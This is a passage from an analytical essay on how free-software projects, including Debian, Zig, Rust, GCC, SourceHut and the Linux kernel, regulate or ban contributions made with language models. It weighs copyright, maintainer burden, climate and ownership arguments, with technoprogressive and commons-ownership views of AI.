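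Suppose a program that converts bank statements fails on one bank's format. Before language models, a programmer who needed it might have found the cause and sent in a fix. Other customers of that bank would have benefited, and the project would have gained someone who understood part of its code. Now the same programmer can have a model write a private converter in a few hours. Even if it works perfectly, the shared program is still broken and the project has missed a potential contributor.

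Codeberg also describes a loss of trust, because maintainers can no longer tell which contributors understand what they submit. Some users instruct their models to hide the signs of machine writing, and people who did the work themselves face accusations that they didn't. Working together becomes harder and less rewarding, so more people work alone with a model, which leaves fewer people to collaborate with. Josh Triplett, a longtime Rust developer, adds that people who rely heavily on models accept more complexity in their code than others, which would make their projects harder for anyone else to join.

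Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind the programming language Zig, treats the same problem as a question of which contributors to invest in. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) writes that a maintainer could often make a change faster than help a newcomer get it right. Zig's maintainers help anyway, because most of a contributor's value to a project comes later, once they know the code and the maintainers trust them. He compares this to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". Frank Denis, one of the contributors they bet on, went on to do extensive work on Zig's cryptography library. Cro accepts that someone could use a model and still be a good contributor. But Zig receives more pull requests than its maintainers can review, and he thinks it irrational to bet on model users when so many other people are waiting.

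The bet has become harder to judge. In August, teams in the Rust project, which develops another programming language, adopted rules on language models for its main repository. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that a polished, well-tested pull request used to show that the contributor had put in effort, understood the code and might stay, but no longer reliably shows any of these things.

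This is the refusers' best argument, because it would hold even if models improved. A flawless patch from someone who has learned nothing still leaves the project without a future maintainer. The argument assumes that people who use models learn little, and that those who now generate private tools would otherwise have contributed to shared ones. Neither Codeberg nor Cro offers figures for either assumption, and the second is doubtful for the many people who could not program before. Raphaël Hertzog, a Debian developer who dislikes the AI industry, expects models to help part of the next generation learn computing and even Debian packaging. In *Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM* (2026), he worries that refusing them would make it harder for a project to attract newcomers.

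A ban can also create some of the isolation that Codeberg fears. Simon Willison reported on his weblog that the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had made their own copy of Zig compile Bun four times faster. They did not plan to offer Zig the change because of its ban. One of Zig's core contributors replied that the project would have rejected the patch anyway because it affected the language's design.

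### Debian's Proposals A and C

Matthias Geiger wrote Proposal A, the strictest text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). It would have added a clause to Debian's Social Contract forbidding direct contributions written with a model's help. That meant packaging, Debian's own software, documentation, translations and the project's websites, but not the "upstream" programs that other people write and Debian distributes. He gave four reasons:

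- **Copyright.** Nobody yet knows whether a model's output can be copyrighted, or whether the licences of its training data apply to it. Debian turns away human work whose legal status is unclear, and Geiger saw no reason to make an exception for machines.
- **Quality.** Debian's packaging conventions have changed over the years, and a model that has learned from all of them mixes old practice with new. An experienced packager would notice, but a beginner wouldn't know what to fix.
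- **Community.** Reviewing generated work wears out the reviewers, and newcomers who depend on a model never learn enough to replace them.
- **Ethics.** AI companies copied the web without regard for licences or for site owners' instructions to crawlers, and overloaded Debian's servers in the process. Geiger concedes that a single session with a model uses few resources. His point is that the session is only possible because of what the companies did.

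The exemption for upstream programs weakens the first reason. If generated code is a legal risk, Debian already takes on that risk when it distributes upstream programs that contain it, and Proposal A would have let this continue. The second reason has held up least well. Geiger writes that a model can never know whether its output is correct, because it only produces likely combinations of its training data. But a coding agent can now build a package, run Debian's automatic checker on it and fix what fails. Even the code host SourceHut (2026), which announced its own ban in August, accepts that models find real bugs, including security bugs, and says that free software has become more robust as a result.

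Ian Jackson's Proposal C lists more complaints, including the exploitation of authors, hazards to users' mental health, and the models' ownership "by horrible people and companies". It concludes that "Ethical and safe use of this technology is almost impossible." Jackson thought a complete ban on generated code impractical because so many upstream projects already accept it. He instead asked contributors not to use the models and decision-makers within Debian to discourage them as far as practical. He also called on free software communities everywhere to reject them.

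His binding rules dealt mainly with how people treat one another. Contributors would have had to draft every message to another person themselves, including bug reports and mailing list posts. They would also have had to disclose any use of a model in Debian work and respect any maintainer's decision to refuse generated contributions. Breaking these rules would have violated the code of conduct.

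One reason to be stricter about language models in email than in code is that people who give a message their attention expect to be dealing with a person. Nelson describes Rust contributors who paste a reviewer's comments into a model and paste its answer back, and objects, "If we wanted an LLM's opinion, we could have asked it ourselves."

### Craft and corporate influence

Some programmers refuse language models simply because they like writing code. Holwerda (2026), in *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*, calls programming a form of artistic expression, no different from writing or painting, and finds it natural that programmers feel about AI as artists do. The MIT hackers who competed for months to shorten a single routine took much the same view of programming. The developers of Fyrox, a game engine, refuse generated code because theirs is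 "a handcrafted game engine", according to Open Source Says No, an online catalogue of such policies.

The argument from craft explains well why someone would not want to use a model. It gives less reason to stop others from using one, unless they are contributing to a project whose members have agreed to work by hand. Many people also write free software because they need the program, and would be glad to have it sooner.

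Others in the free software world see the models as the latest result of damage Silicon Valley had already done to hacker culture. They argue that it gentrified the culture by turning programs that people made for one another into products, and that enthusiasm for AI is almost entirely limited to products. This history is fair enough, given how hard the open source campaign worked to please large companies. SourceHut makes the related complaint that private companies built the models from free software without regard for its authors' wishes or its licences, and now charge rent for access to the models.

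But commercial interest doesn't reliably predict a project's stance on AI. Debian is a volunteer project with nothing to sell, yet Lucas Nussbaum, who wrote Proposal B to allow AI with conditions, noted that many of its contributors find the tools helpful. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of bans, includes Meilisearch, a company that advertises AI-powered search but refuses generated code from outsiders. It also includes a popular list of add-ons for the AI model Claude. The list's maintainer was receiving too many generated pull requests.

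### How much to refuse

Zig's *Code of Conduct* goes furthest, forbidding contributors to use a model for code or prose, or for correcting spelling, translating, finding bugs or brainstorming ideas that they then share. They may not paraphrase its output either. People who don't write English can post in their own language and leave readers to translate. The project also bans all discussion of using chatbots from its official spaces.

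Gentoo, another volunteer-built version of Linux, was early to adopt a ban. In *AI policy approved*, Górny (2024) announced that its council had voted unanimously to forbid any content created "with the assistance of" AI tools, and would reconsider if someone showed that a tool raised no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Górny thought models could be useful to people who knew what they were doing, but he did not trust all contributors to use them competently.

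The Servo browser engine project bans AI-generated content in code, documentation, pull requests and comments. Willison (2025) quotes its developers' reasons, one of which is particular to browsers. A browser engine has to run code from hostile websites, so contributors must consider how an attacker might use each change, and Servo's developers do not trust a model to do that. Azabani (2025), who helped write the policy, sees much less harm in tools that only help a person enter words and symbols, because the writer stays in complete control of the text (*generative ai in servo*).

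The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), which Stallman started, bans much less. GCC's *AI Policy* rejects "legally significant" contributions that contain a model's output or derive from it. The threshold is about 15 lines, as It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* explains. Maintainers may accept smaller changes, and test cases of any size, if the contributor labels them. People can use models to research, debug and look for bugs if they don't submit the output. The maintainers have promised to review the policy by the start of 2027.

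Gard Spreemann modeled Debian's Proposal G on GCC's policy. The proposal would have banned generated output of any length but left contributors free to use AI for research, analysis and criticism. Spreemann pointed out that Debian has strict rules about what goes into the distribution but rarely tells people which tools to use. He objected that a contributor who generates a patch saves time but leaves somebody else to check it. If the contributor only asks a model to explain a bug and then writes the fix, most of that burden stays with the contributor.

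The two code hosts also allow some use. Codeberg says that projects with an active community or a substantial history predating language models are unlikely to be affected, and that it will probably tolerate small experiments. SourceHut forbids new projects from using models to help with code, tickets or emails, and does not want software that makes generative AI easier to use. It discourages, but does not prohibit, using models privately to review code or ask questions. Developers can still keep a copy of the Linux kernel there, although the kernel project accepts AI-assisted changes.

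These rules fit some of the reasons for refusing better than others. Someone worried about copyright or reviewers' time has no reason to object to private use, so the distinction GCC and Spreemann make is sensible. Someone who objects to the energy the models use, or to paying the companies that run them, should object to private use just as much. Yet Jackson only asked people to avoid it, and SourceHut, which puts climate first among its reasons, allows it. Zig comes closest to banning private use, but Cro defends its policy almost entirely as a way of choosing contributors.

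### Electricity and the climate

Holger Levsen's Proposal H stated that damage to the climate is a "deal-breaker". It drew seventeen seconders, more than any other proposal. Levsen wrote that he could not understand how anyone could agree that language models speed up the destruction of the planet and still use them. People had mostly replied that other activities also harm the climate, some of them more, but he did not regard that as an argument. He wrote that if others won't stop, that is all the more reason to make up for what they do. He also considered caring about the climate part of Debian's job, because all of its users live on this planet.

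SourceHut's staff see little value in shorter showers as a response to climate change, but they think individuals can make a difference when they have influence over institutions. They think software engineers are well placed to resist AI, one of the fastest-growing uses of energy. They compare AI to petrol cars, which are also useful but which most people want to replace.

Answering a single question takes a chatbot very little energy. Microsoft researchers, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours (Wh) per query. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Boiling a litre of water takes about 100 Wh. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, warns that companies' own figures are hard to compare because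 they include different things, but those he cites from OpenAI and Google are also well below 1 Wh.

Programmers with coding agents use far more electricity. Couch (2026) points out in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that a session can involve hundreds of requests, most of them long. He estimated the energy needed for each token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and multiplied by the counts in his own logs. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* also uses session logs, and estimates about 600 Wh for a median session and 3,000 Wh for an average day, more than two refrigerators use in a day. Much of the uncertainty is about how much energy a model needs to reread text it has already processed.

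The database *TokWatt* (2026) collects estimates of how much energy language models use. It lists 321 Wh for a coding session, nearly a thousand times its figure for a short chat answer, and 2,150 Wh for a developer's day. Each of these figures rests on two estimates. The 321 Wh is the average of 41 Wh, the bottom of the database's range, and Skeptical Science's 600 Wh, so a given programmer's actual use could easily be several times higher or lower.

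At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American average, generating 2,150 Wh emits a little under 0.9 kilograms, about as much as a petrol car emits in four or five kilometres. A return flight across the Atlantic, to Debian's annual conference for example, emits roughly a tonne per passenger, about as much as five years of working days with a coding agent. These comparisons leave out the emissions from training the models and manufacturing the chips.

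SourceHut warns that planned AI infrastructure will need as much electricity as India. Everything companies have announced may need that much, but forecasters expect them to build far less soon. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that all the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI accounting for about three-quarters of the growth. India already uses more than 1,500. The projected figure is still about double what data centres used in 2025, and some places are affected more than others. In Frankfurt, according to Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues, data centres already use 40 per cent of the city's electricity, and their operators want to burn fossil fuels to meet rising demand.

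By a rough estimate, programmers account for a small part of this. The largest new AI campuses are designed to draw about a gigawatt. At full power, one of them would use 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, enough for some 11 million developers at the database's daily figure. Over a year that comes to just under 9 terawatt-hours, which is about the output of a large power station but less than 1 per cent of the agency's total for 2030.

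Levsen is right that one harm doesn't excuse another. But people compare harms to decide what to give up first, and a Debian developer would do more for the climate by skipping one long flight than by avoiding coding agents for years. SourceHut has a better argument for refusing, which is that a public refusal by engineers might influence what companies build. Hertzog doubts it. He would make the models disappear if he could, and would forbid new data centres unless their owners also built renewable power to supply them. But he ranked the bans last on his ballot, partly because he thinks Debian's statements have a negligible effect on policy-makers. He is probably right about that, and the figures support the data-centre law he wants better than they support a rule about who may contribute to Debian. Levsen did not ask for such a rule. His proposal condemned the use of the models but not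 their users ("Fight the game, but not the players"), and only encouraged contributors to avoid the models.

### Whether anyone can enforce a ban

In Proposal D, which would have accepted AI contributions, Pierre-Elliott Bécue dismissed a ban as "counter-productive and unenforceable". Nobody can reliably tell a good generated patch from a handwritten one, and telling them apart gets harder as the models improve. Geiger had anticipated this objection in Proposal A, where he granted that enforcement could be difficult but argued that a ban is "a statement of intent" by a community that trusts its members to follow it in good faith.

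Free software already has rules that depend on people being honest. Linux kernel maintainers, for example, can rarely check the signed statements that come with contributions. SourceHut lets users decide how much they can afford to pay, and it plans to trust them to follow its AI rule too. It won't scan for generated code, but it will suspend the account of anyone it finds has lied.

Such a rule also simplifies moderation, as Nelson explains. Rust allows some generated code if the author arranges it with a reviewer beforehand, but contributors must label nearly all model-written text they post. Parts of the policy are unenforceable, and Nelson says this "is not a bug". When moderators discover hidden use, they can act on the missing label without having to prove that the person meant harm. Cro thinks people who complain about detection have missed the point, since Zig's policy is about which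 people to invest in. He adds that several contributors who denied using a model gave themselves away in discussion by repeating its mistakes. That will happen less often as the mistakes become rarer.

Good faith works best when people know what a rule forbids, and the programmer Armin Ronacher objects that Codeberg's rule is unclear. Its terms exclude projects that consist "mostly" of generated code, but Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, says he could not give reliable percentages for many of his own recent projects. He would have preferred either a complete ban or rules aimed directly at spam and excessive use of resources. Codeberg's informal guidelines clarify the rule a little but leave a lot to its moderators' judgment. A ban also gives people a reason to accuse each other. Rust's policy tries to limit this by requiring reviewers to report doubts privately and not to treat style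 as evidence.

An honour system also burdens only honest people, who must change how they work or leave, while those willing to lie carry on. Hertzog expected some of Debian's contributors to stop if the project forbade models, and others to quit if it accepted them. At least one contributor, Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded Proposals A, C, G and H, resigned after the vote. In a statement quoted in It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, he wrote that a "neutral stance" in the face of fascism was active collaboration.

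## Technoprogressivism and the case for commonly owned AI

Many developers who want to keep language models out of free software object mainly to the companies that own the models. Others share that objection but conclude that the public should take over the models. Their position resembles technoprogressivism, a political outlook that took shape in the early 2000s, when its supporters mostly debated genetic engineering and life extension.

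### Carrico, Hughes and the declaration

In 2004, transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, were calling opponents of new medical technologies luddites. Dale Carrico, then a doctoral student in rhetoric at Berkeley, objected in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (2004) that this was disrespectful to the original Luddites. He also argued that most people who oppose one technology gladly use others, so someone's opinion of cloning is a poor guide to their opinion of automation.

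He suggested two broader terms. Bioconservatives are hesitant about technology in general and oppose altering human beings because they want to defend what is natural. "Tech-progressives" support technological development and people's freedom to modify their own bodies. They think technology can liberate people if accountable democratic authorities regulate it so that everyone affected gets a fair share of the costs, risks and benefits.

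Carrico set out the politics more fully on his blog, Amor Mundi, in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005). He argued that a new technology is not true progress if its burdens and benefits are shared unfairly, but that democracy and fairness also need technical progress to support them. His slogan was "Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us All." He called for a basic income, universal health care and a democratic world federation. The basic income would let workers leave a bad employer and would offset some of the concentration of wealth caused by automation. These measures would distribute what technology produces without changing who owns the technology.

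The sociologist James Hughes made a similar case in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), under the name "democratic transhumanism". He wanted governments to test enhancement technologies for safety and then provide them to everyone through public health care. He also called his opponents "bioLuddites", the kind of label Carrico objected to. Also in 2004, Hughes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where Carrico was a fellow until 2008. IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology* sets the same two conditions as Hughes's book, regulation first and then universal access.

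In November 2014 Hughes and members of three other transhumanist and futurist groups drafted a joint statement, the *Technoprogressive Declaration*, at a conference in Paris. It opens by calling the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and argues that new technologies could make things much better or much worse (Hughes, 2014). It also seeks allies among organisations that defend workers and the unemployed. Supporters recommitted themselves to it in 2017, according to David Wood, one of its drafters, on his blog, dw2blog.

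Carrico had fallen out with the transhumanists by then. He had never wanted a movement with founding principles for members to sign, as he explained in Amor Mundi (2005), and he came to call transhumanists "Robot Cultists". In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013) he argued that "there is no such thing as technology in general", only particular tools that help some people and harm others. He thought that people who predict the future of technology as a whole present political choices as inevitable. He seems to have kept his own politics. In the reply *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009), Cannon, a transhumanist, reports Carrico's view that transhumanism without the exaggeration would simply be technoprogressivism.

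Carrico was also scornful of AI. He wrote in 2013 that faster chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligent machine soon than a growing pile of sand was. He badly underestimated what computing would make possible over the next decade, but his question about who bears the burdens and who benefits doesn't depend on that forecast.

The institute is still active, and its May 2026 events list included a speaker due to discuss "The Technoprogressive City" (IEET, 2026). In *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, Hughes names AI as the main technological change that a new policy agenda has to address.

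### Progressives and technoprogressives

Techno-optimists also welcome new technology, but they trust markets to direct it. In his 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen praised a "techno-capital machine" that must keep accelerating, as The New Atlantis' *Why the Progress Debate Goes Nowhere* recounts. Carrico had already rejected that position in 2005. He thought market enthusiasts treated the market as natural, much as bioconservatives treated the body, and that both groups used the idea of naturalness to avoid democratic argument.

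Technoprogressives differ less sharply from the left in general. Basic income and public health care are ordinary left-wing demands. But someone on the left can want both and be indifferent to technology, or think society already has too much of it, as some deep ecologists do. Technoprogressives think the left cannot get what it wants without technical progress.

The similarity between "technoprogressive" and "progressive" causes confusion online. In American politics, progressives are on the left, and many of AI's critics are progressives. Goedecke, in *Many anti-AI arguments are conservative arguments*, counts labour unions and the progressive wing of the Democratic Party among the big anti-AI institutions. He finds this strange because he thinks conservatives have historically made most of the arguments these critics use, such as the complaint that AI steals copyrighted work. He has a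 point about copyright, since the programmers who marched for Dmitry Sklyarov in 2001 wanted copyright owners to have less power. Others go further and say the left simply hates technology. The usual answer is the title of an Aftermath article, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*.

Someone can refuse today's models and still be a technoprogressive. Carrico's definition doesn't require welcoming every invention, and he opposed technological development that was unsafe, unfair, unsustainable or undemocratic. A useful question for critics is whether they would accept the same model from an accountable public body that had obtained its training data fairly and ran on clean power. SourceHut's complaint that companies charge rent for models built from free software would not necessarily rule this out. The developers of Fyrox, who want their game engine to be handcrafted,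 would presumably still refuse, but it would be odd to call them anti-technology when they build software themselves.

Some critics also doubt that AI is worth owning. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that left-wing writers have settled on the idea that a language model merely guesses the next word. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, for example, has called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". But a system that can write a working compiler is well worth owning. The free-software developer Hong Minhee points to a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from scratch without internet access, which ran to about 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel.

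### Hong Minhee's argument

In January 2026 Hong (2026), in *Histomat of F/OSS*, argued that free-software developers should reclaim language models instead of rejecting them. ("Histomat" is short for historical materialism, Marx's theory that changes in how people produce things drive changes in society.) Hong was answering a developer called algernon, who wanted projects to block AI companies' crawlers, leave GitHub and shun people who use the models. The argument runs as follows:

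1. AI companies have treated free-software authors with contempt. They overload servers, ignore requests to stay away and give nothing back.
2. Existing licences probably can't stop them. Free licences allow use for any purpose, and a competent lawyer could argue that training a model doesn't create a derived work.
3. Withdrawing code now comes too late to hurt the big companies, which already have it. It mostly deprives people who are trying to build open models.
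4. Training itself does no wrong. The wrong comes afterwards, when a company keeps what it made from everyone's work as private property.
5. Developers should therefore demand that companies free the models. "I want my code to be used for LLM training," Hong writes, but not to produce proprietary models.

Hong sees AI training as the next gap in copyleft and finds a precedent in how licences dealt with earlier ones. When companies distributed GPL programs without their source code, the licence required them to supply it. TiVo, which made video recorders, supplied the code but locked its machines so that they wouldn't run altered versions, and version 3 of the GPL closed that gap in 2007. Other companies ran modified programs on their own servers without distributing them, so the Affero GPL (AGPL) required them to offer the source code to people who used the programs over a network.

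The proposed remedy is a "training copyleft". It would allow anyone to train a model on the code, provided they released the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) under a compatible licence and documented the training data. The same conditions would apply to anyone who adapted the model, and to a company that only offered it over the internet.

This fits Stallman's idea of freedom well but has a legal weakness. Copyleft is enforceable only where copyright applies. Hong concedes a lawyer could argue that the law lets a company train on public code without permission. If that is right, the company doesn't need the licence and can ignore its terms. Earlier versions of the GPL did not have this problem, because distributing a program clearly requires permission.

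Even if courts decided that training needed permission, companies could filter out code under the new licence. Google has long forbidden its staff to use AGPL software for a similar reason. Hong rightly argues that a licence creates social pressure even when it is hard to enforce, but AI companies have so far withstood a great deal of it.

Other writers doubt that licences are the right tool. Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, warns that creators who respond to AI by adopting more restrictive licences or ceasing to publish may destroy the commons they set out to build. *Open Source Power* quotes with approval an essay in which Erlend Sogge Heggen complains that the movement never had a plan for freeing anything except code.

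In *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*, Hong (2026) partly accepts the charge of naivety and describes licensing as just the first example that came to mind. Governments might instead compel companies to release their models, or public bodies might build their own. In a later exchange, Hong admitted that the licensing idea was "cute" and restated the aim as reclaiming the models for the public good.

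### What a change of owner would fix

Hong's second essay quotes Marx, who wrote that workers needed time to learn to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital". On this view, the Luddites were right to be angry but attacked the wrong thing. flyingpenguin's *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact* argues similarly that if the politics of AI lies in who owns and operates the models, the answer is public computing power and workers' control over how employers use AI.

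Marx underrated the Nottinghamshire knitters, who mostly knew which frames they objected to and left the others alone. The Yorkshire croppers are a harder case for Hong because a shearing frame did their job no matter who owned it. Common ownership would not have saved their trade, although it could have funded their retirement.

Common ownership would not resolve several objections to language models. Codeberg argues that people who can generate a private tool stop contributing to shared ones. That would happen just as readily with a publicly owned model, and perhaps more readily if the model were free. Maintainers would still have to check careless pull requests. A data centre would use as much electricity under a public owner, though that owner could choose to build less or buy cleaner power. Common ownership does answer the complaints about rent, secrecy and corporate control, which are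 serious but only part of the case for refusal.

Some people would also lose out if nobody used language models. Hong, whose first language is Korean, needed one to follow a subtle English essay by the German technology critic tante, and had to copy the text by hand because the site appeared to feed garbage to AI crawlers. Tante had argued that models cut readers off from authors, but Hong could not have read the essay without one.

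Goedecke, in *The left-wing case for AI*, builds his whole argument from practical uses of AI. People with poor sight or limited movement can control computers by voice, and people with brain fog can get help with writing. Patients with unusual illnesses can research them and make their case in language that doctors respect. Someone without a professional education can write a calm, faintly threatening letter that gets a bureaucracy to act, and any pupil who wants a private tutor can have one.

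The argument about disability is his strongest, and he thinks so too. He quotes a reader with limited sight who started school in 1987 and could write by hand only with his head against the page, which was uncomfortable. The reader had to write this way more than he wanted, and would have had to do it even more without computers. He suspects his life would have been worse if people on the left had rejected computers then as they now reject AI.

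The argument about schools is weaker. Goedecke compares models' mistakes with those in mathematics lessons, about 42 per cent of which contained errors in a 2016 study. But in a footnote he guesses that the typical pupil's education will suffer because cheating is so easy, while the most motivated pupils will do much better. A technoprogressive would have to count that as a failure of fair distribution.

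Goedecke and Hong differ on ownership, which Goedecke's essay hardly mentions. A company can provide every benefit on his list, at least while it keeps the price low. Kayser-Bril, in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, agrees that machines can improve everyone's lives if people share the benefits fairly, but doubts that generative AI works that way. Goedecke's examples are a reasonable reply on access, but they don't cover what his readers should do if the company raises its price or withdraws the model, which is Hong's question.

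### Public models and local ones

Some commonly owned models already exist. In 2022 a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers trained a model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. In September 2025 Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They published the weights and training code, and documented the data so that others could reconstruct it. The technologist Ben Werdmuller cites Apertus as a fully open model in a post that endorses Hong's *Histomat of F/OSS* and shares its title. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, also publishes the training data for its Olmo models.

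Cooperatives are rarer. The best established is probably READ-COOP, a European cooperative whose members include archives and universities. It runs Transkribus, which uses AI to read historical handwriting. READ-COOP shows that users can own an AI service together, although reading such handwriting takes far less computing power than training a general language model.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of the companies instead. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that they built their models from the work of millions of people without permission or payment, and he promises a bill to give the public a direct stake in the largest ones. This would share the profits, as Carrico's basic income would have shared the gains from automation, but it would not by itself let anyone study or change a model. It would also give the public a financial interest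 in the growth of companies it might want to restrain.

The simplest option is to download an open-weight model and run it oneself. neonvagabond.xyz's *How to use a large language model ethically* recommends this because it avoids supporting centralised services or adding to demand for data centres, and because a company cannot quietly change a model on a user's own computer. MEDLab (2026), a laboratory at the University of Colorado, set up a research assistant called Genly this way. It runs small versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on a rented server, with a free-software interface.

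In *Six years of Pluralistic*, Doctorow describes running each day's blog post through a model on his laptop to find typing errors. It catches three or four, and about half of what it flags is not a mistake. He expected readers to object and called their position "purity culture". He pointed out that transistors and satellites also have disgraceful people in their history, and that when Microsoft dominated office networking, programmers copied its protocol and released a free version. He thinks people should seize technology in the same way now.

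### Dependence on the companies

Critics replied that Doctorow had not seized much. He said he caught typos with Ollama, which he called an open-source language model, but Ollama is a program for running models that other people have trained. Brennan, in *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow*, adds that Ollama is a venture-backed product built on a volunteer project, llama.cpp, whose required copyright notice it omitted for over a year. Brennan also rejects the comparison with transistors, writing that people object to AI because of harm that is happening now, and that this has little to do with its inventors' characters. Brennan and Hong are right that Doctorow chose the weakest version of the other side's argument.

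The broader objection is that a model remains a corporate product even when copies are free. Google and Meta decided what went into Gemma and Llama, paid for the training and took text from people who had not agreed to it. MEDLab can change its interface, but it can't inspect the training data or afford to train a replacement. If the companies stop releasing weights, MEDLab will be left with the old ones.

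This is true, although downloading a model changes who has power over it. The company can't raise the price of a copy that people already have, read what they type into it or take it away. Someone who downloads a model gets a good part of what Stallman wanted from software, including the ability to alter it by further training, but gets no say in the next model.

The fully open models address more of the objection. The Apertus team left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if they did so after their text had been collected. Many authors never knew they could opt out, so this falls short of consent. In 2025 a group led by the non-profit EleutherAI went further and trained two small models, Comma, entirely on text in the public domain or under open licences. They performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of similar size. A useful language model therefore doesn't have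 to depend on a corporate training run or on text taken without a licence.

But the Llama models that Comma matched were already two years old, so anyone who insists on freely licensed training data probably has to accept a weaker model.

According to Hong, tante objects to the idea of reclaiming AI because a rival to the leading models would cost billions and do the same environmental damage. Hong concedes that the size of current models forces a centralised, corporate structure. Cost alone need not rule out a public model, since European governments found several billion for the particle collider at CERN. But a collider lasts for decades, whereas a public laboratory trying to keep pace with the companies would have to pay for a new model every few months. A public model a year or two behind would be much cheaper and would still do most of what Goedecke describes.

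Free-software developers already have to choose between open and closed models. Sashiko, a program that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, is open source and belongs to the Linux Foundation, but its public service ran on Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the Linux kernel mailing list thread *Stop false review statements*, one developer said that open models were not as good and that running one at the necessary scale would take a lot of hardware. Another replied that he would much prefer an open model, even if it was worse.

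## The case for using AI as hackers use any tool

Most free-software projects that accept contributions made with language models judge them as they would any others and hold the person who submitted them responsible. These projects have not decided that AI is good, or who should own it. Some programmers go much further and think the models are the best thing to happen to hackers in decades, because programmers can build more with them and other people can build software for the first time. Both groups call AI a tool, so people often treat them as one camp, but a project can permit the models without sharing that enthusiasm.

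### Debian's winning text

Marc Haber's Proposal E, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", won Debian's vote in August 2026. Under it, Debian "neither endorses nor prohibits" generative AI tools. The project accepts that they can leave volunteers more time for work that takes judgement, and it applies its existing rules to their use. Contributors should understand, review and test a model's output, and change it where necessary. Anyone planning to file bugs or send patches in bulk should discuss it with the project first, and a person must oversee the process and answer for the results. Contributors must also not share embargoed security bugs or other confidential material with external AI services unless the project has explicitly authorised it.

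Haber's text encourages people to disclose their use of AI but does not require it, while Lucas Nussbaum's and Pierre-Elliott Bécue's permissive proposals both asked for disclosure. Debian takes no position on whether anyone can own the copyright in a model's output. It relies on contributors to avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify", which is hard to do when a model's output doesn't show where the code came from.

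People can disapprove of generative AI and still permit it, as Tobias Frost did in Proposal F, which lost. He wanted contributors to avoid it where practical and to prefer human authorship, but he left the decision to them because Debian has long relied on its members' judgement and has not prescribed how they work.

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that after the vote, reviewers still have only the changed lines to judge by. Established Debian developers can usually upload new versions of their own packages without anyone's approval, so the person responsible for a change may be the only one who has read it. The article cites an OX Security analysis of more than 300 repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools. It found that the generated code was no worse per line than human-written code, but there was much more of it,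 and teams stopped doing the slow work of reading, running and discussing it.

A volunteer project also has few ways to hold people accountable. It can reject a change, stop trusting the person who sent it or take away their right to upload. These penalties hardly matter to a stranger who sends one patch and disappears, though they matter a great deal to a developer who spent years earning the right to upload.

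### The Linux kernel's signature and its tag

The Linux kernel's rules are more formal. Every patch has a "Signed-off-by" line, which is the contributor's promise that they have the right to submit it. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must never add this line, because only humans can legally make the promise. The person who signs must review all the generated code, make sure its licence is compatible with GPL version 2, and take full responsibility for the code.

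A companion document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, tells contributors not to submit anything they can't understand and defend. If a contributor can't, maintainers may reject the whole patch series without a detailed review. Maintainers may also treat generated work like any other, ask for extra tests, move it down the queue or refuse it outright, so an individual maintainer can be much stricter than the project. The guidelines also cover older tools such as Coccinelle, which uses a script to make the same change in many places. The message that added them to the kernel documentation says they contain "fundamentally no new or unique rules".

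Linus Torvalds wanted the Linux kernel's guidelines to treat language models as just another tool. In January 2026 the kernel maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this assumed the kernel was immune to AI slop, meaning low-quality material that people produce in volume with AI and leave for others to check. Torvalds (2026) replied on the kernel's mailing list that people who send slop will never label it, so the documentation could only be for "good actors". He also refused to let the documentation endorse either the view that AI will be a disaster or the view that it will revolutionise software engineering. He is right that a document won't stop careless people. But somebody still has to reject their patches, and the guidelines help only by allowing them to do it quickly.

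Torvalds (2025) argued that all code raises the same copyright questions, whatever tool produced it, and that the kernel already contains millions of lines of generated definitions for AMD's graphics chips. The comparison is limited because AMD knows what its generator worked from and can vouch for the result, whereas someone submitting a model's output usually can't trace where it came from.

Kernel developers have had more trouble deciding how to label the models' work. LWN reported that Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, first suggested the "Co-developed-by" tag, which developers otherwise use to credit a human co-author. The rules that came with Linux 7.0 in 2026 instead called for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the exact model, and the Linux kernel documentation excluded basic tools such as compilers and editors. In July Christian Brauner complained that naming models gave "free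 advertising to proprietary software companies". Corbet (2026) circulated a patch that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", and the project adopted it.

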